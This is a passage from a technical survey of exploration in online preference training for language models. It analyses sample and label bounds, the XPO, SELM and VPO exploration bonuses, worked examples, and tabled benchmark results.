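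For this sampler, Wu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but only in the limit of many rounds, when the reward estimate is already close to the truth. The result does not limit how long a rare response might take to appear. In simulations with ten possible responses, the derivative-based sampler did best, but plain sampling from the current policy was competitive, which they attribute to the randomness that the penalty leaves in the policy. Ten responses are easy to search, so the simulations provide little evidence about rare responses in a language model.

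### The base model as a limit on computation

So far we have counted only the labels that learning requires. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and samples separately. A label is one query to the source of rewards, and a sample is one response drawn from a model. Plain online DPO labels everything it draws, so the two counts are equal. Their analysis uses linear softmax policies, which can represent a language model with all its layers frozen except the last.

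They measure coverage by the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, $C_{\text{cov}}$. This is roughly the number of reference samples that it takes to find a good response by chance. Some algorithms, including XPO, need a number of labels that doesn't depend on $C_{\text{cov}}$. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples does depend on it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and at least $\beta^{-3}$ features, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of at least order

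$$\min\big\{\, C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)} \,\big\}$$

The exponential term is about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$, 22,000 at 0.05 and $5 \times 10^{21}$ at 0.01. The proof uses a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. No policy in the class is likely to write that response unless its weights already point almost exactly at $\theta^*$. An algorithm can therefore either search the space of weights, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or sample from the base model until the response appears. Choosing carefully what to label doesn't help with either search.

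Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests a label for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier labelled pairs don't cover well. In the two-response problem at $\beta = 0.01$, this phase would draw around 268,000 responses before finding an $a$, but it would not label the pairs that compare $b$ with itself, whereas online DPO would label all of them. A later phase labels pairs from an improving policy, which the algorithm simulates by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws. The final model generates answers in the same way, so a single answer can take on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws.

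Training the policy to explore, for example by adding a bonus to the DPO loss, would avoid that extra computation at the time of use. But Foster and colleagues also prove that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the linear softmax class can guarantee both a small number of labels and a running time polynomial in $e^{1/\beta}$ and the number of features. XPO is one such algorithm. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features, so that a policy produces almost nothing useful unless its weights nearly solve the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, so gradient descent on a bonus may still work well on ordinary language data.

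Exploring step by step can sharply reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a good response takes 20 steps, and at each one the optimal policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to take the right step. The optimal policy is then $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole response, although the ratio at each step is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that returns to partial responses and explores from there, using a number of samples that is polynomial in the per-step ratio. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a linear softmax form at every step, which doesn't follow from having that form for whole responses.

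### Where the exponential cost goes

These results are all compatible with the exponential lower bound for online DPO, because each relies on an assumption that either excludes the two-response problem or shifts its difficulty from the number of labels to something else.

| Result | Assumption that does the work | Where the cost remains |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, online RLHF | Bounded and accurate reward model | Coverage constant that multiplies the reward error |
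| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | Batches above the coverage threshold | Size of the first batch |
| Kim and colleagues, designed sampler | Known features for every response | Computing the design |
| Wu and colleagues, optimism | A bonus for uncertain rewards | Computing the bonus |
| Wu and colleagues, derivative-based | Unlimited number of rounds | Wait for the first useful samples |
| Foster and colleagues, SpannerSampling | Unlabelled samples counted separately | Number of samples |

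The two-response problem at $\beta = 0.01$ shows what the assumptions exclude. A reward model trained without any examples of $a$ might misestimate the reward of $a$ by 0.5. Because the reference policy writes $a$ only about 4 times in a million, the model's mean squared error is below one millionth, so it counts as accurate in Song and colleagues' sense. Multiplying the square root of that error by the coverage constant gives a bound of about 260 on the shortfall. The actual shortfall is less than 1, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

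Kim and colleagues' theorem breaks down for a different reason. The optimal policy in this problem produces $b$ about 5 times in $10^{17}$, so its features hardly vary and $\lambda$ is about as small as that probability. The required batch grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The theorem is informative when the optimal policy still produces a variety of responses and the first batch already contains some evidence about which are better. It explains how ordinary online sampling can quickly turn that evidence into an accurate policy, but it doesn't explain how the first evidence about a very rare response gets into the data.

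## Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO)

Preference data can provide evidence about a very rare response only if some policy generates that response. Exploratory Preference Optimization tries to make this happen through the training loss. The loss pushes the policy away from responses that the reference policy usually generates, even before any label has marked them as worse, and so shifts probability to other responses. Xie and colleagues present the method as a one-line change to online DPO.

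### The algorithm

The developer chooses the number of rounds $T$, the KL weight $\beta$ and an optimism weight $\alpha$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy and the dataset starts empty. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$, one response $y$ from the current policy and one response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy.
2. Ask the annotator which of the two is better.
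3. Add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Choose the next policy to minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_i(\pi)$$

Here $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the DPO loss on the $i$-th pair, and both sums run over all the data collected so far. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that scores best on held-out data.

The sum of log-probabilities is the exploration bonus. The update minimises the total loss, which is lower for a policy that gives less probability to the stored reference responses. With $\alpha = 0$ the bonus disappears, and XPO differs from online DPO only in that one response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

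In the two-response problem where online DPO fails, the first pair almost certainly contains two copies of $b$, and the bonus then breaks the tie between the candidate policies after that first round. At $\beta = 0.01$, $\log \pi(b)$ is close to 0 for the reference policy and about −37.5 for the optimal policy, so XPO picks the optimal policy for any positive $\alpha$. The next pair then compares $a$ with $b$. If $b$ wins, XPO may return to the reference policy for a while, but each further stored copy of $b$ strengthens the bonus until XPO tries $a$ again. The example favours XPO, though, because there are only two responses and any probability taken from $b$ has to go to $a$.

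### Why lowering the term is optimistic

Optimistic algorithms usually estimate rewards explicitly and then add something for uncertainty. XPO has no separate reward estimate, and the link to optimism comes from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. Rearranged, that solution is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$$

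$V^*(x)$ is the highest KL-regularised score that any policy can reach on the prompt $x$. It cancels out of the DPO loss, but XPO's bonus acts on it.

Any policy $\pi$ is the optimal policy for some reward function $r_\pi$, with its own best score $V_\pi$. Averaging the identity over the reference policy's responses gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}\right] = V_\pi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,r_\pi(x,\tilde y)\,]$$

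The right-hand side is how much a policy could improve on an average reference response if $r_\pi$ were the true reward. Lowering $\log \pi(\tilde y)$ makes it larger. So among policies that fit the labels equally well, the bonus favours the one whose implied rewards leave the most room for improvement. The reference average is needed because preference labels determine only differences between rewards, and raising every reward by the same amount would not mean that more improvement is possible.

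Xie and colleagues prove the identity token by token. Each point in a response has a best KL-regularised score still attainable from there. Under the optimal policy, $\beta$ times the log-ratio for a token equals the reward for that token plus the resulting change in the attainable score. When these terms are summed over a whole response, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. This works for text because the current text and the next token fully determine the next state. It fails for individual transcripts when the next state is partly random, for example when another speaker replies unpredictably, and the theorem excludes such cases.

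Measuring optimism against a baseline policy may make exploration inefficient. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) analyses XPO and two related algorithms and argues that this can happen when exploration follows uncertainty about the gap between each response and the baseline. To choose between two strong responses, a learner needs to know how they compare with each other. Uncertainty about how much better each is than a weak baseline can be a poor guide to that.

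### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy generates A with probability 0.90, B with 0.099 and C with 0.001, and the annotator has compared only A and B. Let $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose the labels imply that B's reward is one point higher than A's. The DPO loss is then lowest when the odds of B against A are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the reference odds, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.90 to 0.73.

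The DPO loss does not determine how often the policy writes C. A policy that writes A 55% of the time, B 45% and C 0.1% has the same DPO loss as one that writes A 28% of the time, B 22% and C 50%, so only the bonus distinguishes them.

Let $c$ be the share of C. A and B divide the remaining $1-c$ in the fixed ratio, so the exact bonus, averaged over the reference policy's responses, is

$$0.999 \log(1-c) + 0.001 \log c + \text{constant}$$

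Its derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$-\frac{0.999}{1-c} + \frac{0.001}{c}$$

At $c = 0.001$ this is $-1 + 1 = 0$, so when C is at its reference share, the exact bonus pushes it neither up nor down, whatever the ratio of A to B.

However, XPO computes the bonus from a finite number of reference responses, and only about 10% of the time do 100 draws contain any C. When they don't, the average bonus is $\log(1-c)$ plus a constant. This average falls as $c$ rises, so minimising it moves probability from A and B to C.

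The table gives the change in each version of the bonus, per draw, compared with leaving C at 0.1%. The update favours lower values.

| Share of C | Exact bonus | Sampled bonus, no C drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.0014 | +0.0009 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.0067 | −0.0090 |
| 50% | −0.685 | −0.692 |
| 99% | −4.593 | −4.604 |

In a typical set of 1,000 draws, 999 are A or B, and each pushes $c$ up with a force of about 1.001. The single C pushes it down with a force of 1,000, which cancels the upward pushes. A sample without C has no such downward push, so the initial push towards C arises because the sample is small and doesn't indicate whether C is any good.

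The exact bonus can still produce exploration if the update finds the true minimum, as the theory assumes. The objective peaks at C's reference share and is lowest where nearly all the probability is on C. This is the intended optimism, since no label rules out that C is excellent. XPO would then generate C in the next round, the annotator would compare it with a reference response, and the DPO loss would start to determine its share too. But gradient descent starts at the peak, where a small nudge in the wrong direction sends C's share towards zero. This direction also reduces the objective, because a terrible C would lower the average quality of the reference responses and make the best policy look slightly better by comparison.

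### Where the probability goes in a language model

A language model is unlikely to produce the same long response twice, so the sample omits nearly every possible response, including ordinary ones. If each response had its own parameter, lowering the probability of the sampled responses would mainly raise the probability of others that were already relatively likely. The model would switch to slightly different wordings of the same answers, and a response like C would gain very little probability.

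Language models share parameters between responses, so the effect of the bonus depends on how they generalise. For example, in a linear softmax policy, which gives each feature of a response a weight, the derivative of the exact bonus with respect to a weight is the feature's average under the reference policy minus its average under the current policy. The derivative is zero for every weight when the two policies are equal. Once training has moved the policy away from the reference, the bonus raises the weights of features that have become more common and lowers the weights of those that have become rarer.

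The exact bonus therefore mostly amplifies changes that the DPO loss has already started. If the labels favour worked examples, the bonus pushes the policy to write even more of them, which may lead to good responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes. If the best responses have a feature that no labelled pair has made more common, the exact bonus doesn't help the policy find them. Only sampling noise does, and its average effect shrinks as the sample grows. The bonus also doesn't distinguish unusual good responses from unusual bad ones. Only later labels can do that, and the policy uses up some of them on each bad direction it tries.

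### Coverability and the guarantee

How many labels this takes depends on how many substantially different directions there are to try. Xie and colleagues measure this by coverability. For a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ may be any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, coverability is also equal to a simple sum: take the highest probability that any candidate gives to each response, and add these up. In the two-response problem, one candidate nearly always writes $a$ and the other nearly always writes $b$, so the sum is about 2. With the reference policy in place of $\mu$, the largest ratio at $\beta = 0.01$ is about 268,000.

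A large policy class can have low coverability if its policies overlap. But if the class has, for each of $K$ responses, a policy that always writes that response, coverability is $K$, and the learner has to search through all $K$ responses whichever sampling distribution it uses.

Theorem 3.1 gives XPO's guarantee. It assumes that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the class contains the optimal policy. It also requires a constant $V_{\max}$ such that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ is at most $V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in the class and every response. Finally, each update must find the exact minimum of the loss over the class. With a suitable $\alpha$, the final policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the optimum on the KL-regularised objective $J_\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most order

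$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

For a fixed reward range, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$. This rate has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ doesn't make the guarantee useless the way it does for online DPO.

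The proof splits the shortfall of any policy $\pi$ into two parts:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi^*\big] \;+\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,e_\pi\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,e_\pi\,]\Big), \qquad e_\pi = \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - r$$

The bonus controls the left part, which is negative when the policy gives reference responses less probability than the optimal policy does. The part in brackets is the error in the policy's implied rewards when its own responses are compared with reference responses. XPO draws one response from each source so that its labelled pairs make this same comparison. The DPO loss keeps the error small on past pairs, but a new policy may produce responses that past policies hardly ever produced. Coverability limits the probability of such poorly covered responses, summed over all rounds, to at most $2C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$.

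For a flexible language model, coverability could itself be enormous. The only general upper bounds on it in the paper are the number of possible responses and $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, and the second is again exponential in $1/\beta$. So the theorem improves on passive exploration when the candidate policies have structure that the reference policy fails to cover. For example, when rewards are linear in $d$ known features and each response counts as a single action, a more general version of the theorem gives a shortfall of order $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\, d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers the optimal one.

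### The cost of strong preferences and a small beta

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the shortfall becomes $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the number of labels. This second factor is about 55 for a reward range of 1, about 163,000 for a range of 3 and about 485 million for a range of 5.

It comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. Raising the reward gap between two responses from 5 to 6 raises the better one's chance of winning only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so a learner needs many more labels to distinguish these two gaps than to distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1. This is more likely to matter in XPO because it compares the policy's responses with those of the reference policy. Once the policy is far better than the reference, nearly every label favours the policy's response, so the labels provide little information about how much better it is.

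Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees for the model share it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disputes that it is intrinsic. It presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, with a proven guarantee that avoids the exponential factor, and argues that the factor reflects a real weakness of the existing algorithms and not just loose analysis. It also points out that, in practice, one response in a pair often wins almost every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model this implies a large reward range, so the older bounds are weakest in a common case.

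The other difficulty is computational. For linear softmax policies, the DPO loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so gradient descent can find its minimum. The bonus curves the other way, like the hill in the three-response example, so the sum can have several low points. If the weights are scaled to represent rewards, the curvature of the DPO loss doesn't depend directly on $\beta$, while the curvature of the bonus grows as $\alpha/\beta^2$, or as $1/\beta$ when $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$, as the theorem requires. Xie and colleagues therefore expect the minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, and they note that the loss becomes convex once $\beta$ is about as large as the reward range.

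The theorem therefore gives the greatest savings in labels where the update is hardest to compute. It bounds only the number of labels and assumes that the exact minimum can be found. Foster and colleagues proved a hardness result for algorithms of this kind, which suggests that better optimisers would not be enough to solve the problem, at least in the worst case.

### The 2024 experiment

The first version of the paper, a May 2024 preprint, includes a test on a language model. Xie and colleagues added the bonus to the loss in an open-source pipeline for iterative DPO, starting from a fine-tuned version of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. In each of three iterations, the current model wrote two responses per prompt, and a separate preference model, also based on Llama-3-8B, labelled the pairs. The comparison model went through the same pipeline with $\alpha = 0$.

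Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. The AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
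| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO is slightly behind on all three benchmarks after the first iteration and ahead on all three after the second and third. Optimism could produce this pattern, because an optimistic policy may be worse until new labels correct it, but so could chance. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on the chat benchmarks. XPO's final leads are smaller than that, at 2.0 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Other groups have since rerun XPO against plain iterative DPO.

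On GSM8K, plain DPO gained 4 points in the first iteration and then lost them, ending just below the starting model. XPO kept most of its gain and finished 3 points ahead. It also led narrowly on the four other academic tests in the paper's main table. But plain DPO led on all four additional tests in the appendix, by 2 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by less than 1 point on the rest.

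The preprint also compares XPO with the pipeline's original final model, which used eight generated responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and kept the best and worst. XPO beat that model on Arena-Hard (27.2 to 23.1) but lost on AlpacaEval (29.35 to 31.7) and GSM8K (75.97 to 78.62). Plain DPO with two responses per prompt also beat the original model on Arena-Hard, so XPO's win there is not clear evidence that the exploration bonus helps.

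The experiment differed in several ways from the algorithm that the main theorem covers. Both responses in each pair came from the current model, although Xie and colleagues say that sampling this way can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small. The bonus used the responses in the labelled pairs, so after the first iteration it pushed the model away from its own recent responses rather than the reference policy's. They also clipped the log-ratios in the bonus to between −500 and 500 to keep training stable. With the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.1, this corresponds to a $V_{\max}$ of 50, which makes the general limit $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$ on coverability about $10^{217}$.

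Three updates are also very few. Xie and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for large batches, in which the number of updates grows as $V_{\max}C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)/\varepsilon$. Even with $V_{\max} = 1$, a coverability of 100 and a target shortfall of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 updates.

The bonus was very weak. Its weight $\alpha$ was 0.00001 in the first iteration, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of a preferred response with a weight of $\beta/2 = 0.05$, which is 5,000 times the largest $\alpha$. The DPO loss constrains only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so a weak but steady push on both could still add up. But the final update had no bonus, so any benefit to the final model came through the first two updates and the responses those updated models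 wrote. Xie and colleagues left the experiment out of the version published at ICLR 2025, where they describe their focus as purely theoretical.

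## Two bonuses derived from an optimistic reward model: SELM and VPO

XPO's bonus acts directly on the policy, and its link to optimistic rewards appears only after some algebra. Two other methods from May 2024 start with the reward model and arrive at almost the same term. They are SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), and VPO, from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024).

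Both start from ordinary reward-model training. A finite dataset leaves many reward models that fit about equally well but disagree about responses that nobody has compared. SELM and VPO choose among them by asking how well the best policy would do if each one were true. With $\mathcal{L}(r)$ as the loss for fitting a reward model $r$ to the preferences, the objective is

$$\min_r \; \mathcal{L}(r) - \alpha V(r), \qquad V(r) = \max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\}$$

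The best policy for the chosen reward model then generates the next responses. Cen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 method in control theory.

### Why the reward needs a zero point

As written, the objective could improve forever without the optimiser learning anything about any response, because adding 10 to every reward raises $V(r)$ by 10 and leaves the fit unchanged.

SELM closes the loophole by subtracting the average reward of the reference policy's responses. VPO considers only reward models whose average reward is zero over a fixed distribution of responses, which Cen and colleagues call the calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The developer's choice of this distribution affects which reward models count as optimistic.

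For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy writes A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The labels put B's reward one point above A's, and nobody has compared C with either. The first three reward models below give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. The fourth adds 10 to every reward.

| Reward of C | $V(r)$ | $V(r)$ minus the reference average | $V(r)$ minus the reward of A |
|---|---|---|---|
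| 0 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| −3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0, with 10 added to every reward | 10.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Both corrections remove the effect of the added constant and rank the reward model with an excellent C highest. But when the zero point is the reference average, the reward model with a terrible C scores higher than the one with a mediocre C (0.37 against 0.12), as can also happen with XPO. Using a calibration policy that always writes A avoids this.

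### From the reward model to a policy loss

For SELM, the maximum over policies has a closed form:

$$V(r) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$$

Zhang and colleagues then write the reward in terms of the policy, as in DPO: $r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy becomes the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all responses, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The whole bonus therefore comes from the subtracted reference reward. Leaving out a constant, the loss to minimise is

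$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

VPO uses the same identity as XPO: $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $V(r)$ for every response to a prompt, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. VPO averages it over the calibration policy's responses, whose mean reward is zero, which leaves

$$V(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

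VPO's online loss is therefore the same as SELM's, except that the responses in the bonus come from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the two losses are identical, and they also match XPO's apart from the scaling of $\alpha$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* treats all three methods as versions of one objective. Li and colleagues argue that bonuses of this kind can cancel out completely.

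### What SELM's gradient does

Written as an average over the current policy's own responses, the bonus changes the parameters in the direction

$$-\alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,\big], \qquad w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w(y)$ equals $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the policy's implied reward, so it is 2 for a response whose probability has halved in training and 1/2 for one whose probability has doubled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bonus steers the model towards high-reward responses. But this reward is the policy's own estimate, and for a response that nobody has compared, it reflects only how training on other responses has generalised. As with XPO, the average push is zero while the policy equals the reference policy.

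"Self-Exploring Language Models" argues that SELM corrects DPO's tendency to move probability to unseen responses indiscriminately. Its theorem states that the bonus lowers the probability of the responses that a reward-minimising policy would write, whichever policy supplies the implied rewards. But the proof shows that this reward-minimising policy is always the reference policy. The theorem therefore only restates the bonus and doesn't show that the bonus separates good unseen responses from bad ones.

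### How far SELM's loop can leave the data

The practical version of SELM starts from an offline dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues split the data into three portions and use one per iteration:

1. The current model writes one new response to each prompt in the portion.
2. PairRM, a small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks the new response against the dataset's preferred and rejected responses. The best and worst of the three become the training pair.
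3. The model trains on the DPO loss plus the bonus, which lowers the log-probability of the new response.
4. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next iteration.

The bonus acts on the new response even when PairRM ranks it best, so the two parts of the loss then pull in opposite directions.

A training pair contains at most one new response, and it contains none if PairRM ranks the new response in the middle, which would happen a third of the time if the rankings were random. Each portion has about 20,000 prompts, so a kind of response that the model writes once in 10,000 draws would appear about twice per iteration. The first batch of responses comes from a model that has not yet trained with the bonus, so the bonus can affect only the responses in the second and third batches.

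Replacing the reference policy each round loosens the KL penalty. If the estimated rewards stayed the same, three rounds at a given $\beta$ would end at the same policy as one round at $\beta/3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is one point higher than another's, one round can multiply its odds over the other by 22,000, and three rounds by about $10^{13}$. The loop can therefore move far from the starting model, but the labels guide it only towards responses that resemble ones PairRM has ranked.

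### VPO's guarantee for linear rewards

Cen and colleagues prove a bound for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. If the weight vector has length at most $C$, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most order

$$e^{\,2C + C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}, \qquad \kappa = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average shortfall per round thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The constant $\kappa$ grows when calibration uses responses that the reference policy rarely writes. For the calibration policy that always writes A in the example above, $\kappa$ is only 2.

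Unlike XPO's guarantee, VPO's has an explicit exponential in $1/\beta$. With $C = 1$, the exponential factor is about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 3.6 billion at $\beta = 0.05$. The factor appears because VPO draws both responses in a pair from the current policy, while its zero point depends on the calibration policy's responses, so the proof has to allow for a current policy that rarely produces those responses. XPO avoids this factor by drawing one response from the reference policy, but that may work less well in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* compared the two ways of sampling in iterative DPO. The final model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time with both responses from the current policy and 89.4% with one from the initial policy.

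A similar bound holds for a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than to the loop above. The bound is exponential in the largest allowed log-ratio between a policy and the reference policy, and that maximum can grow as $1/\beta$. Zhang and colleagues credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues.

VPO's theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage over passive sampling. Wu and colleagues proved a bound for passive sampling that is also exponential in $1/\beta$ but grows only as $\log T$.

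Optimism did slightly better in small simulations in both papers. Cen and colleagues tested VPO on a problem with one prompt and ten responses, and on another with varying prompts, 50 responses and ten features. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a well-chosen $\alpha$ had a slightly larger total shortfall than plain estimation in the first 100 iterations, but a smaller one in the long run. Wu and colleagues used six responses and $\beta = 1$, and found nearly equal rates of learning with and without optimism, but a slightly smaller total shortfall with it.

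None of these problems contains a response that is hard to find. In the ten-response problem, the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 3.9%. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 2.7. The results suggest that optimism can use labels a little more efficiently among common responses, but they provide no evidence about rare ones.

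### Optimism online, pessimism offline

VPO has one formula for both kinds of training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + s\,\alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)], \qquad s = +1 \text{ online}, \; -1 \text{ offline}$$

With the minus sign, the added term raises the probability of the calibration responses. If these come from the reference policy, the term further penalizes moving away from that policy. If they are the preferred responses in the dataset, the term resembles supervised training on them and counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

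The reason for the switch is that overestimating a reward has different consequences with and without new labels. Suppose a familiar response has a reward of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a reward of either 3 or −3, with equal probability. An optimistic policy writes the unfamiliar response. If new labels arrive and ten are enough to reveal its quality, the policy either keeps writing a response worth 3 or returns to the familiar one after ten bad answers. Over 1,000 answers, its expected average reward is 1.98, compared with 1 for a policy that never tries the unfamiliar response. Without new labels, the optimistic policy keeps writing the unfamiliar response whatever its quality, so its expected average reward is 0.

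The danger grows with the number of unfamiliar responses. A policy that maximises estimated reward tends to pick responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Online training corrects these estimates because the picked responses get labelled, but offline training leaves the errors in the finished model.

Cen and colleagues show that the minus sign produces pessimism in the usual reinforcement learning sense. The offline problem is a game in which one side chooses a policy to maximise reward, and the other chooses the reward function that is worst for that policy, subject to a penalty for fitting the labels badly. The solution is the policy that does best under its own worst plausible reward function. With linear rewards, its shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ labelled pairs, provided the pairs vary enough in the features that matter.

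By this argument, the right sign for the bonus depends on whether new labels will arrive. A run that samples new responses but scores them with a fixed reward model never corrects that model, so it should be pessimistic. The same applies to the last update of an online run, because no new labels follow it. Xie and colleagues turned off XPO's bonus for their final iteration, but SELM keeps the same $\alpha$ to the end.

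Wu and colleagues challenge the need for either sign. They prove that plain estimates achieve the same rates as optimistic methods online and pessimistic methods offline, though with the exponential factor in $1/\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy so close to the reference policy that optimism and pessimism are largely unnecessary.

Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. They trained Llama2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Google's Flan-T5-XL. VPO was more accurate on all three models than DPO and IPO, another offline method. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 steps, while VPO's held steady over the full 3,000. However, the calibration responses were the correct answers, so the extra term also trained the model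 directly to produce them, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from pessimism and how much from supervised training.

### Both methods against iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues tested SELM on Zephyr-7B-SFT, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. They trained Zephyr with one ordinary DPO pass, then three iterations of either SELM or DPO. Cen and colleagues ran VPO on the same Zephyr model in nearly the same way and took their DPO results from the SELM paper. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

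| Stage | Zephyr, DPO | Zephyr, SELM | Zephyr, VPO | Llama-3, DPO | Llama-3, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.01 | 8.01 | 8.01 | 22.92 | 22.92 |
| Initial DPO pass | 15.41 | 15.41 | 15.41 | – | – |
| Iteration 1 | 20.53 | 20.52 | 22.53 | 30.89 | 31.09 |
| Iteration 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 21.84 | 33.91 | 33.53 |
| Iteration 3 | 22.19 | 24.25 | 22.15 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

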